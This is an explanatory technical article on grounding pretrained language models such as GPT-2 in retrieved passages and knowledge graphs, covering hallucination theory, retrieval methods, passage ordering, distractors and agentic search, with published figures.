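# Grounding pretrained language models such as GPT-2 in external knowledge, and the risk of hallucinated facts

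## What a pretrained model knows, and what it means to ground its text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use those probabilities to write. Developers pretrain it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts those documents well. The pretrained model writes fluently on almost any subject, but some of what it writes is false. Grounding means basing the model's text on evidence, which can be outside text, entities or facts that someone supplies for that piece of writing. Hallucinations are generated claims that are false or that the evidence does not support.

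GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a convenient example of how this works because it is small by present standards, its weights are public, and researchers tried many of the grounding methods on it first.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 performs one operation. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a piece of text, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, built up from single bytes, so it can represent any string at all. To produce text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

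$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The text a model conditions on has a maximum length, called the context window. GPT-2's is 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words of English. Any evidence must fit in this window along with the question and the answer generated so far.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. They trained all four on WebText, about 8 million web pages (40 GB of text) collected by following links that users had upvoted on the discussion site Reddit. Nobody checked the pages for accuracy. The researchers also removed every Wikipedia page, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have complicated their analysis. This matters for grounding experiments, most of which use Wikipedia as evidence, because GPT-2's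 training data contained those facts only where other web pages repeated them.

The standard score for a language model is perplexity. One takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, averages these, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big)$$

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing evenly among twenty options. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles scored per word, the smallest GPT-2 scored 37.50 and the largest scored 17.48. The previous record was 18.3.

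OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "trained simply to predict the next word". This training objective has no term for truth, and a biography with the wrong birth year has almost the same tokens as one with the right year.

### Facts in the weights

A model has to learn some facts to predict text well. For example, it will score better if it gives "Darwin" a high probability after a mention of the author of *On the Origin of Species*. A model's parametric knowledge is the facts it can produce from its weights alone, with no evidence in its context window.

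Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's factual knowledge on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with a few sample questions and answers in the context to show the format. The largest GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by a baseline that returns the most common answer for each type of question. Systems of the time that looked up documents and extracted an answer from them scored between 30% and 50%. This gap was already a strong argument for supplying evidence to the model.

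The model's probabilities carried information about its accuracy. On the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability, 63.1% of the answers were right. But its thirty most confident answers include California as the largest US state by land area (with a probability of 59.2%) and Janet Yellen as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve (51.5%). Both answers are wrong but plausible, since California is a large state and Yellen had held the post of chair.

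In longer passages, errors accumulate but the text stays fluent. Continuing a text about the Reconquista, the largest model attributed the expulsion of Muslims from Spain both to a victory by a "Ferdinand IX" at the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189 and to Saladin's capture of Jerusalem in 1187. Saladin did capture Jerusalem that year, but the city is at the other end of the Mediterranean from Spain. The passage also correctly dates the end of the Reconquista to 1492.

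### Why good prediction still leaves errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that fits its training text well will generate falsehoods even if that text contains none. Neither the size of the model nor the quality of the web pages is therefore needed to explain these falsehoods.

Their proof turns any language model into a classifier for the question "Is this statement valid?" Half the test statements come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are random picks from the plausible errors, of which there are $m$. The classifier answers yes whenever the model gives a statement a probability above $1/m$. Writing $c$ for this classifier's error rate, $k$ for the number of valid statements and $q$ for the probability that the model generates an error, they show that

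$$q \ge 2c-\frac{k}{m}-\delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold, and they argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small. The ratio $k/m$ is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a person's birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. So when valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model must generate a good number of invalid ones.

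Birthdays illustrate the result clearly because they follow no pattern, so neither a person nor a model can work out one they have not come across. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the result predicts that the pretrained model will be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The result uses the count of facts seen once because of the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical idea that uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

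The theorem is about models that match their training text, so it does not make falsehood inevitable for every system. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless as a model of language. Further training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

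### Evidence in the context window

The most direct remedy is to put the missing facts into the context window. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, write this down for a version of GPT-2 that holds conversations:

$$P(r\mid U,D)=\prod_{t}P\big(r_t\mid g(U,D),\,r_{1:t-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the conversation so far, $D$ the documents, $r$ the reply, and $g$ a function that trims conversation and documents to fit the window. The model still predicts the next token, but it conditions on more text. The evidence shifts the probabilities, but the weights still contribute to every token, and nothing in the equation forces the reply to agree with $D$. Trimming matters because the evidence can be long. In the dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, the evidence for one turn of conversation averaged 1,625.6 tokens, well over GPT-2's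 limit even without the conversation itself.

That dataset is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), and much of the research on grounded dialogue depends on it. Paid online workers chatted in pairs, one as the apprentice, a curious learner who could talk freely, and the other as the wizard. Before each of the wizard's replies, a retriever, the component that searches a collection and returns passages, displayed parts of Wikipedia articles that matched the starting topic and the last two turns. The wizard selected the sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply, with instructions not to simply repeat the source. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, including commuting, bowling and Gouda cheese. One test set has new conversations about topics from the training set. A harder one has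 58 topics that never appear in the training set, so a model cannot rely on what it learned about them from other conversations.

The collection is valuable because the clicks record which sentence a person relied on for each grounded reply. The replies are a less reliable standard, because people do not confine themselves to the encyclopedia. In a conversation about Elvis Presley, one wizard mentioned a grandfather who had heard "Hound Dog" live in Memphis, which no Wikipedia sentence supports.

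### Faithful and factual

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, trained models to play the wizard, some with a retriever over all of Wikipedia and some without. Human judges found false content far less often in the replies of the models with a retriever. In one example, the apprentice calls the footballer Thierry Henry an all-time favourite and asks for the wizard's view. Without retrieval, the pretrained model BART produced a reply in which Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. He is French and was born in 1977. A version of BART with a retriever gave the correct year and described him as a French coach and former player. Another retrieval version also gave the correct year but described him as the current manager of the club Monaco, a job he held at the date of the researchers' copy of Wikipedia but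 no longer held when they wrote the paper.

Is the Monaco claim a hallucination? It matches the evidence and it is false, so the answer depends on the standard. Text is faithful if the evidence supports every claim in it, whether or not the evidence is true. Text is factual if its claims are true of the world, whether or not the evidence supports them. Taking the article in the Wikipedia copy as the evidence, and 2021 as the present, the claims about Henry fall out like this:

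| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Born in 1977 | Current manager of Monaco |
| Unfaithful | No longer manages Monaco | Born in 1931; played for England's youth teams |

No model wrote the claim at the lower left, but one with more recent parametric knowledge might have produced it despite the old article, and it would have been true. BART had no article to be faithful to, so its claims are in the bottom row only by comparison with what the other models could look up. Claims have to be judged one at a time, because a single verdict on a whole reply can hide differences between them. The reply that mentioned Monaco, for example, also contained the correct birth year.

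Better grounding moves claims from the bottom row of the table to the top, but whether a claim in the top row is true still depends on the evidence. A model that closely follows an outdated article can still repeat outdated facts.

An unfaithful claim is an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the evidence and an extrinsic hallucination if it cannot be checked against the evidence. "Born in 1931" is intrinsic if the evidence gives 1977. If the evidence were only that one sentence about his birth, the claim about the England youth teams would be extrinsic, because the sentence doesn't mention teams. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of both in one reply. The evidence lists Bryan Singer as the director of *X-Men 2*, but the reply names Patrick Stewart, which is intrinsic, and adds the year 2004, which is extrinsic.

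Both terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines them slightly differently. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the document, and extrinsic errors add material that a reader could not infer from it. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each of the four systems tested included unsupported content in more than 70% of its summaries, mostly of the extrinsic kind. Even for the best system, only about one in ten of the unfaithful summaries were true. Those systems are now outdated, but the result for the journalists' own summaries is still relevant. Of these, 76.9% had unsupported content, because journalists know things that the body of the article leaves out.

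Maynez and colleagues concluded that unsupported content is acceptable when it is true and improves the summary. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) is much stricter, requiring a grounded reply to use all the necessary knowledge in the supplied text and add none from the model's weights. In their example, a personnel department asks a model about job applicants based on their résumés. A reply that omits a qualification harms the applicant, and one that adds an achievement from the weights is unfair to everyone else. They also note that a correct answer is weak evidence of grounding, since the reply may still omit needed facts or add ones that the supplied text doesn't contain.

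The permissive view seems fine for a chat about football. The strict view is safer when someone will act on the text, because a person who has the evidence can check whether a claim follows from it. To check whether an unsupported addition is true, they would have to find more evidence.

Later papers use "extrinsic" differently. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) reserves it for content without a basis in the model's training data, while Kalai and colleagues use it for contradictions of the training data or of external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that what a benchmark measures depends on the definition it uses. A "hallucination rate" may measure unsupported claims or false ones, and the Monaco claim falls into only one of these categories.

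### From GPT-2 to current systems

Current models have context windows far longer than GPT-2's, so 1,625 tokens of evidence fit easily. Developers also train them to follow instructions, such as to answer only from an attached document, and many models can search the web while composing a reply. A live search might well have caught the change of manager at Monaco. But the basic operation is still to generate text token by token. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the established paradigm and still lists the confident statement of incorrect "facts" among the critical problems. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models with search, because search does not always settle the question and a model can still guess. Unsupported claims persist, at rates that vary a good deal with the task and the definition.

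Someone building a grounded system therefore starts by finding the right passages or facts and putting them into a form the model can use as evidence. The builder then trains the model to add knowledge to its weights or to teach it to stay with the evidence it is given. The next step is to test whether the text depends on that evidence, for instance by changing the evidence and seeing whether the text changes too. If the dependence is weak, the builder can steer the choice of words during generation. The system should abstain when there is too little evidence to answer a question, and whatever it does write still needs to be checked against the evidence, claim by claim.

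## Retrieving passages and fitting them into the prompt

A retriever might search all of Wikipedia or a company's files for evidence, but only a few passages will be relevant to any one question. Retrievers mostly find these passages by matching words or comparing vectors.

### Matching words and comparing vectors

BM25, the standard word-matching method, dates from the 1990s and is still in wide use. It scores a passage $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up one contribution from each query word $w$:

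$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the length of the passage and $L$ is the average length in the collection. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is large for rare words and small for common ones, so in the query "When was Thierry Henry born?" the surname counts for far more than "was". Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* that the setting $k_1$ controls how much repeating a word adds to the score, and the setting $b$ controls how heavily the formula penalises long texts. With a common default of $k_1=0.9$ and a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its idf value, two occurrences contribute 1.31 times that value, and ten contribute only 1.74 times.

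BM25 takes no account of meaning. A passage that gives Henry's "date of birth" earns nothing for the query word "born". Dense retrieval tries to fix this with neural networks called encoders, which turn a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. One encoder, $E_Q$, handles queries and another, $E_P$, handles passages, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(d)$$

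Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together, so "born" and "date of birth" can end up with similar vectors. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the query when a question arrives.

How well dense retrieval works depends heavily on training. *From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) compared retrievers on Natural Questions, searching 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. BM25 ranked a passage containing the answer first for 22.1% of the questions. DPR, a dense retriever trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, did so for 48.7%. Contriever, a dense retriever trained without such pairs, reached 22.2%, about the same as BM25. DPR's lead over BM25 was smaller when the first hundred passages were counted, with the answer found for 85.7% of the questions by DPR and 78.3% by BM25.

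### Prepending a passage to an unchanged model

The simplest way to use a retrieved passage is to put it before the text and let the model continue as usual. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) studied this method, which they call In-Context RALM, in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works with models available only through an API. Earlier systems mostly changed the model's architecture or trained it further.

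The relevant passage may change as the text moves on, so the system searches again at regular intervals. If it searches every $s$ tokens, the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n/s-1}\ \prod_{i=1}^{s}p_\theta\big(x_{sj+i}\mid[\mathcal{R}(q_j);\,x_{<sj+i}]\big)$$

The query $q_j$ is the last $\ell$ tokens before the search, $\mathcal{R}(q_j)$ is the retrieved passage, and the square brackets denote the concatenation of the passage and the text so far in the context window. Apart from the added passage, this is the formula for ordinary next-token prediction.

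Ram and colleagues chose to search every $s=4$ tokens, using the last $\ell=32$ tokens as the BM25 query. The system replaces the previous passage with the top result. Searching more often lowered perplexity but takes more time, partly because the model has to reprocess everything that follows the new passage. A very short query leaves out the context, while a long one dilutes the most recent words, which matter most for what comes next. If the passage and text together exceed the context window, the system drops the oldest text.

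In language modelling experiments by Ram and colleagues, BM25 did better than all three dense retrievers they tried. None of the three had been trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, and the queries were fragments of running text, which may explain why the result differs from those on Natural Questions. For question answering, they used DPR.

BM25's top passage is often not the most useful one, so they also trained a reranker, a second model that reorders a retriever's best results, to choose among BM25's top 16. For each training example, they ran the smallest GPT-2 once with each candidate and measured how much probability it gave to the next four tokens of the real text. The reranker learned to prefer passages that raised this probability, while GPT-2 stayed fixed.

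Ram and colleagues measured word-level perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set of Wikipedia articles, after removing those articles from the collection that BM25 searched.

| GPT-2 size | No passage | Top BM25 passage | Passage chosen by trained reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 37.5 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| Medium | 26.3 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Large | 22.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| XL | 20.0 | 16.6 | 15.4 |

With the reranker, the medium model (345 million parameters) predicts these articles slightly better than the XL model (1.5 billion) does without a passage. The XL baseline of 20.0 is higher than the 17.48 that Radford and colleagues reported for the same model, so only comparisons within the table are fair.

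Retrieval was especially likely to help GPT-2 because its training data excluded Wikipedia. Models trained on Wikipedia also improved, though sometimes only slightly. BM25 retrieval lowered the perplexity of Meta's open model LLaMA-7B from 9.9 to 8.8, but that of LLaMA-33B only from 6.3 to 6.1.

The source of the added text affects perplexity. Abdallah and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2 and BM25 and got a perplexity of 29.56, in line with the table. When they replaced the Wikipedia passage with a document that another language model had written for the query, perplexity rose to 42.20 with documents from Llama 3.3 70B and 39.27 with documents from GPT-3.5. Both are worse than the 37.5 for GPT-2 small with no passage.

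### Why lower perplexity does not show faithfulness

In the perplexity test, GPT-2 only assigns probabilities to an article that people have written, so it generates no claims to compare with the passage. The 32 tokens in each query also come from that article. When a model generates text, the query consists of its own recent words, and if these are false, the search may go wrong too.

Perplexity also averages over every token, and most tokens state no facts. A passage on the right subject makes the article's names, technical terms and style easier to predict. Suppose it raises the probability of 99 tokens in a 100-token text by a tenth, but halves the probability of the remaining token, the correct birth year. Perplexity still falls by about 8%, although the model is now less likely to get the year right.

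Question answering is a more direct test because the model has to produce the answer itself. Ram and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B two passages from DPR without training it to use them. Its score on Natural Questions rose from 12.0% to 31.0%, and its score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose from 54.8% to 60.1%. The passages clearly helped, but a correct answer is still only weak evidence of grounding.

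### When the evidence does not fit

In-Context RALM avoids the space problem by using one short passage at a time. A conversation may need more. The 1,625.6 tokens of evidence for an average turn in *Wizard of Wikipedia* are spread over 61.2 sentences, or about 26.6 tokens per sentence. If 200 of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens go to the conversation and the reply, then

$$\frac{1{,}024-200}{26.6}\approx 31$$

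so roughly half of the sentences fit.

The crude solution is to fill the context window and cut off whatever doesn't fit. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the smallest GPT-2, after shuffling the sentences so that the one used by the human wizard could appear anywhere. That sentence was cut in 53% of the test cases, close to the share expected from the arithmetic. In those cases, GPT-2 had to rely on the conversation, any related sentences that remained, and its parametric knowledge.

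### Choosing sentences with KnowledGPT

KnowledGPT, Zhao and colleagues' system, selects the evidence before passing it to GPT-2. It first uses BERT, a language model that processes a text as a whole and is better suited to scoring text than to writing it. BERT takes the conversation together with one candidate sentence $d_i$ at a time and produces a vector $e_i$ for each.

An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a sequence step by step, then picks sentences in turn. At step $t$ it has a state $s_t$ that reflects the sentences it has already picked. A small network combines $s_t$ with each $e_i$ to give a score $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the scores become probabilities:

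$$P(d_i\mid U,d_{j_1},\dots,d_{j_{t-1}})=\frac{\exp(\alpha_{t,i})}{\sum_k\exp(\alpha_{t,k})}$$

$U$ is the conversation. The network adds the most probable sentence to the selection, updates the state, and repeats until it picks a special stop signal or reaches a limit. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Zhao and colleagues set the limit at one sentence because that gave the best replies.

The selector has to learn what a good choice is, and Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that would work without records of which sentence a person had used. They made substitute labels from the human replies. Their measure of overlap was F1, which combines the share of one text's words that appear in the other with the share in the opposite direction:

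$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They ranked the candidate sentences by their overlap with the human reply, then added them in order until the overlap of the whole set peaked. They trained the selector to predict these sentences and GPT-2 to write the human reply from them.

After this warm-up, training alternates between two kinds of update. In the reinforcement step, the selector samples a sentence and GPT-2 writes a reply from it. The reward is the F1 between this reply and the human one, minus the average reward. Choices that score above the average become more likely, so the selector learns which sentences GPT-2 can turn into good replies. In the curriculum step, GPT-2 trains on a mixture of the substitute labels and the selector's own choices. The mixture starts with only the labels, which are easier, and gradually shifts towards the selector's choices, including its mistakes, so that GPT-2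 adapts to the kind of evidence it will receive in practice.

Most of the benefit came from the substitute labels. Without the warm-up, F1 on familiar topics fell from 22.0 to 18.3, and without the alternating updates it fell to 20.4. The full system compares with simple truncation like this:

| | Truncation, seen topics | KnowledGPT, seen topics | Truncation, unseen topics | KnowledGPT, unseen topics |
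|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the human reply | 18.7 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 20.5 |
| Knowledge relevance, rated by people (0 to 2) | 1.22 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Perplexity | 14.6 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

KnowledGPT wrote better replies than the system that filled its window with sentences, but had worse perplexity. Perplexity here measures how well each system predicts the human reply, and a full window is more likely to contain the sentence that the human used. Raising KnowledGPT's limit from one sentence to three also improved perplexity on seen topics, from 19.2 to 17.2, but lowered F1 from 22.0 to 21.1.

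Lack of space was only part of the problem with truncation, because irrelevant sentences can do harm even when everything fits. Zhao and colleagues ran both systems on a second dataset, of conversations about films, where the documents were short enough to fit whole. KnowledGPT still had the higher F1, 13.5 against 10.8.

The selector's choice matched the sentence that the human wizard had clicked in only 28.0% of cases on seen topics and 25.4% on unseen topics. A random choice among 61 sentences would match less than 2% of the time. Accuracy is this low, even though the system's replies were rated highly, because a conversation rarely has just one suitable sentence. If the apprentice says only that they have started watching *Star Trek*, the wizard could talk about its creator, its films or its spin-off series, and the click records only one person's choice. The selector is marked wrong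 if it picks another relevant sentence, even one that paraphrases the clicked sentence. The human ratings fit this explanation, because the judges saw only the clicked sentence as evidence and still gave KnowledGPT's replies 1.71 out of 2 for relevance.

Neither relevance nor F1 measures faithfulness, though. A reply can be relevant to a sentence but get the date in that sentence wrong. The reward is overlap with what a person wrote, so the system is also rewarded for repeating any unsupported remarks that person made.

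### What long context windows changed

Current context windows have more than enough room for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, but larger documents can still fill them. Meng and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The documents average about 7,850 tokens, so a window of 131,072 tokens, modest by current standards, holds only about 16 of them.

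Earlier experiments on BrowseComp-Plus had therefore given the model only the first 512 tokens of each document, which loses evidence as truncation did for GPT-2. Meng and colleagues instead cut the documents into passages of at most 250 words, so that a search could return any part of a document. With this change, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 47.6% to 51.6% when it used SPLADE-v3, a retriever that learns how much weight to give each word.

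Short passages have their own weakness, since many questions need several facts at once. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used news questions that each draw on two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages from a dense retriever contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with these ten passages, and 86% when it received every article that held a needed fact, plus twenty others. The 86% is optimistic because the needed articles were guaranteed to be included, but the difference suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence rather than reading it.

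Retrieving passages by similarity works poorly when the question and the evidence have little in common on the surface. One test question asks which character cannot eat Brandade, and the evidence is a sentence in a long book snippet saying that Stuart has been vegan for years. This sentence answers the question because Brandade contains fish. In one version of this test, with two relevant sentences hidden in a million characters, a dense retriever had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, to be sure of including both.

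Cutting up documents also separates passages from their titles and authors. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions about research papers that identified the paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Five models each did better when they read all eleven candidate papers than when they read retrieved paragraphs from the same papers. Adding the paper's title and abstract to each paragraph helped four of the five. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but adding a title to each passage takes little effort. Meng and colleagues did so routinely.

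### Passage order

A passage's position in the prompt can affect whether a model uses it. Early tests of long inputs found that models used material at the beginning and end more reliably than material in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. When they placed one relevant passage among four harmless ones, accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last.

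Later results vary with the model and the task. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models were weak on evidence in the middle mostly when inputs were shorter, and that with longer inputs they did worse on evidence near the beginning. In *BERAG* (2026), Qwen3-VL still answered questions about images much better when the right document was among the first four of twenty. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no effect of position in Claude, even with the context window 97.5% full, but its task was to look up drug measurements by exact identifiers, which is easier than recognising a relevant paragraph. Training can help. After training on the examples in *LongCrafter* (2026), two small models located the right document almost perfectly at every tested position among twenty, while versions trained on other data fell to about 71% and 40%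 as the evidence moved later.

The position of the question also matters, sometimes far more. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens of other, solved problems. The accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%, while three of the four newer models stayed within four points of their usual accuracy. But when the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. In a shorter context of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models tested back to within four points of normal. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) likewise found that models answer better when the evidence comes before the question. Models of this type read from left to right, so they can use the evidence while processing the question only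 if the evidence comes first. It is therefore safer to put the question last.

### Distracting passages

If models favour certain positions, it would seem sensible to put the best passages there. Cuconasu and colleagues found that this hardly helps, because of distracting passages, which look relevant and do not contain the answer. They measured how distracting a passage $p$ is for a question $q$ by showing the model that passage alone and asking it to answer or else to output "NO-RESPONSE":

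$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage counts as a hard distractor if it leads the model to answer more than 80% of the time. Adding one to a prompt that also contained the right passage lowered accuracy by about six points. For more than 60% of questions, a dense retriever's top ten results included at least one hard distractor.

Retrievers select text that resembles an answer, so they rank distractors highly along with the evidence. Moving the top results to the positions the model weights most heavily therefore gives both more influence. With real search results, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7% with passages in the order suggested by controlled tests and 71.0% with passages in random order. The difference was not statistically significant. The choice of retriever mattered much more. With passages in ranked order, accuracy was 51.2% with BM25 and 68.0% with a dense retriever.

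*The Distracting Effect* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that stronger retrievers return more distracting irrelevant passages than weak ones. Random passages do little harm by comparison. A passage that contradicts the evidence may do the most harm. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document so that it conflicted with the rest cut a model's accuracy on medical examination questions from 35.1% to 22.8%. A longer context window is therefore no reason to fill it. Models that combine several passages internally can also make more unsupported claims as the number of passages grows.

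### Reranking and searches run by the model

A reranker helps a system keep fewer and better passages. It usually reads the query and a passage together, which is more accurate than comparing two vectors computed separately, but much slower. Systems therefore run it only on the first retriever's best results. On Natural Questions, Abdallah and colleagues used a large language model to reorder BM25's results, and the share of questions with the answer in the first passage rose from 22.1% to 49.0%. The share with the answer anywhere in the top hundred stayed at 78.3%, because a reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

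The largest change since GPT-2 is that the model can now run the search. In ordinary retrieval the system searches once, with the user's question, before the model starts to write. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic retrieval as retrieval in which the model decides whether to search, writes the query, reads the results and may search again. This suits questions that need several facts, because the model can use a fact from one search to write the next query.

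It has also brought BM25 back into favour. Meng and colleagues found that models write queries as experienced users of web search do, with keywords and exact phrases in quotation marks. One query combined "90+7", "attendance" and 61700. With BM25 over passages, gpt-oss-20b answered 57.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with 41.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a large dense retriever trained mostly on other kinds of query. Reranking BM25's top fifty passages raised this to 68.9% and reduced the number of searches. A reranker that reasons in words before deciding did no better than simpler ones. In one case it rejected a relevant passage because it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single idea.

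BM25's settings need care when the documents are long. The same model scored 25.9% when BM25 searched whole documents with its default settings, and 50.6% with $k_1=10$ and $b=1$, which give more credit for repeated search terms and penalise length fully. Meng and colleagues chose these values using the test questions, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, also adjusted BM25 for long documents, and their system scored 74.6% on the same benchmark with GPT-5 and 83.1% with GPT-5.5. An earlier system using GPT-5 had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with a dense retriever.

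The settings account for only part of that gain. The earlier systems placed the top five results in the context window. In Pi-Serini, a search collects up to 1,000 documents but shows the model only five short excerpts. The model can then page through more excerpts or open a document and read part of it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) reports that letting the model inspect results before fetching them similarly reduced context from 68,100 to about 47,000 tokens per question.

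The model now selects the evidence itself, a job Zhao and colleagues gave to a separate selector, and it still misses some of it. With GPT-5.5, the Pi-Serini searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence, but the model was shown excerpts from only 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%. Leaving some documents unopened did no harm, since an excerpt can be enough to answer from. In code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that changing an agent's search tool changed its score for finding the right files by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across setups with different language models.

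## Supplying entities and relations from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact separately, whereas a passage of text mixes it with other details. Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Thierry Henry, year of birth, 1977). Henry is an entity, meaning a particular person, place, work or other thing. The object can be a value, such as a year, or another entity, as in (Thierry Henry, country of citizenship, France). France has its own triples, so the facts form a network.

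Wikidata, a public knowledge graph edited by volunteers and bots, holds several billion such statements about 100 million items, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Each item has its own identifier, which distinguishes people with the same name. A triple can also have qualifiers, which *Wikontic* (2025) describes as added context such as a date or place. A qualifier giving the date Henry left Monaco would show that he no longer manages the club.

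### Writing triples into the prompt

The simplest way to use triples is to write them out as text. *Common Corpus* does this for all of Wikidata by replacing identifiers with names, which gives lines such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". For a conversation about Henry, the prompt could begin:

> Given the knowledge: Thierry Henry, year of birth, 1977; Thierry Henry, country of citizenship, France; Thierry Henry, occupation, football coach.

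The conversation follows, and the model writes its reply as usual. At roughly ten tokens per triple, GPT-2 could fit about 80 triples in the space that 31 sentences from *Wizard of Wikipedia* would take.

### Copying concepts into GPT-2's text

A plain list makes poor use of the links between triples. *Language Generation with Multi-Hop Reasoning on Commonsense Knowledge Graph* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020) introduces GRF, a system that follows these links while the smallest GPT-2 generates text. It uses ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge whose entities are concepts, in triples such as (volcano, made of, lava).

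The full graph is too large to search at every word, so GRF first extracts a subgraph. It matches the nouns and verbs in the input to concepts, then collects their direct neighbours. It keeps the 100 neighbours linked from the most concepts in the subgraph, then expands the subgraph once more in the same way. The final subgraph averages about 200 concepts and 1,100 to 1,300 triples. A small neural network then gives each concept a vector that reflects its neighbours and its relations to them.

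As GPT-2 writes, it computes a vector $h_t$ at each step that represents the text so far. GRF uses this vector to decide which concepts are relevant to the next word. Concepts from the input start with a score of 1, and scores spread outwards along the links. A newly reached concept $v$ gets the score

$$s(v)=\max_{(u,r)}\big(\gamma\,s(u)+R_t(u,r,v)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a concept that already has a score and $r$ is the relation linking it to $v$. The relevance $R_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that GRF computes from $h_t$ and the vectors of the triple. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.5, controls how much of the earlier score carries over.

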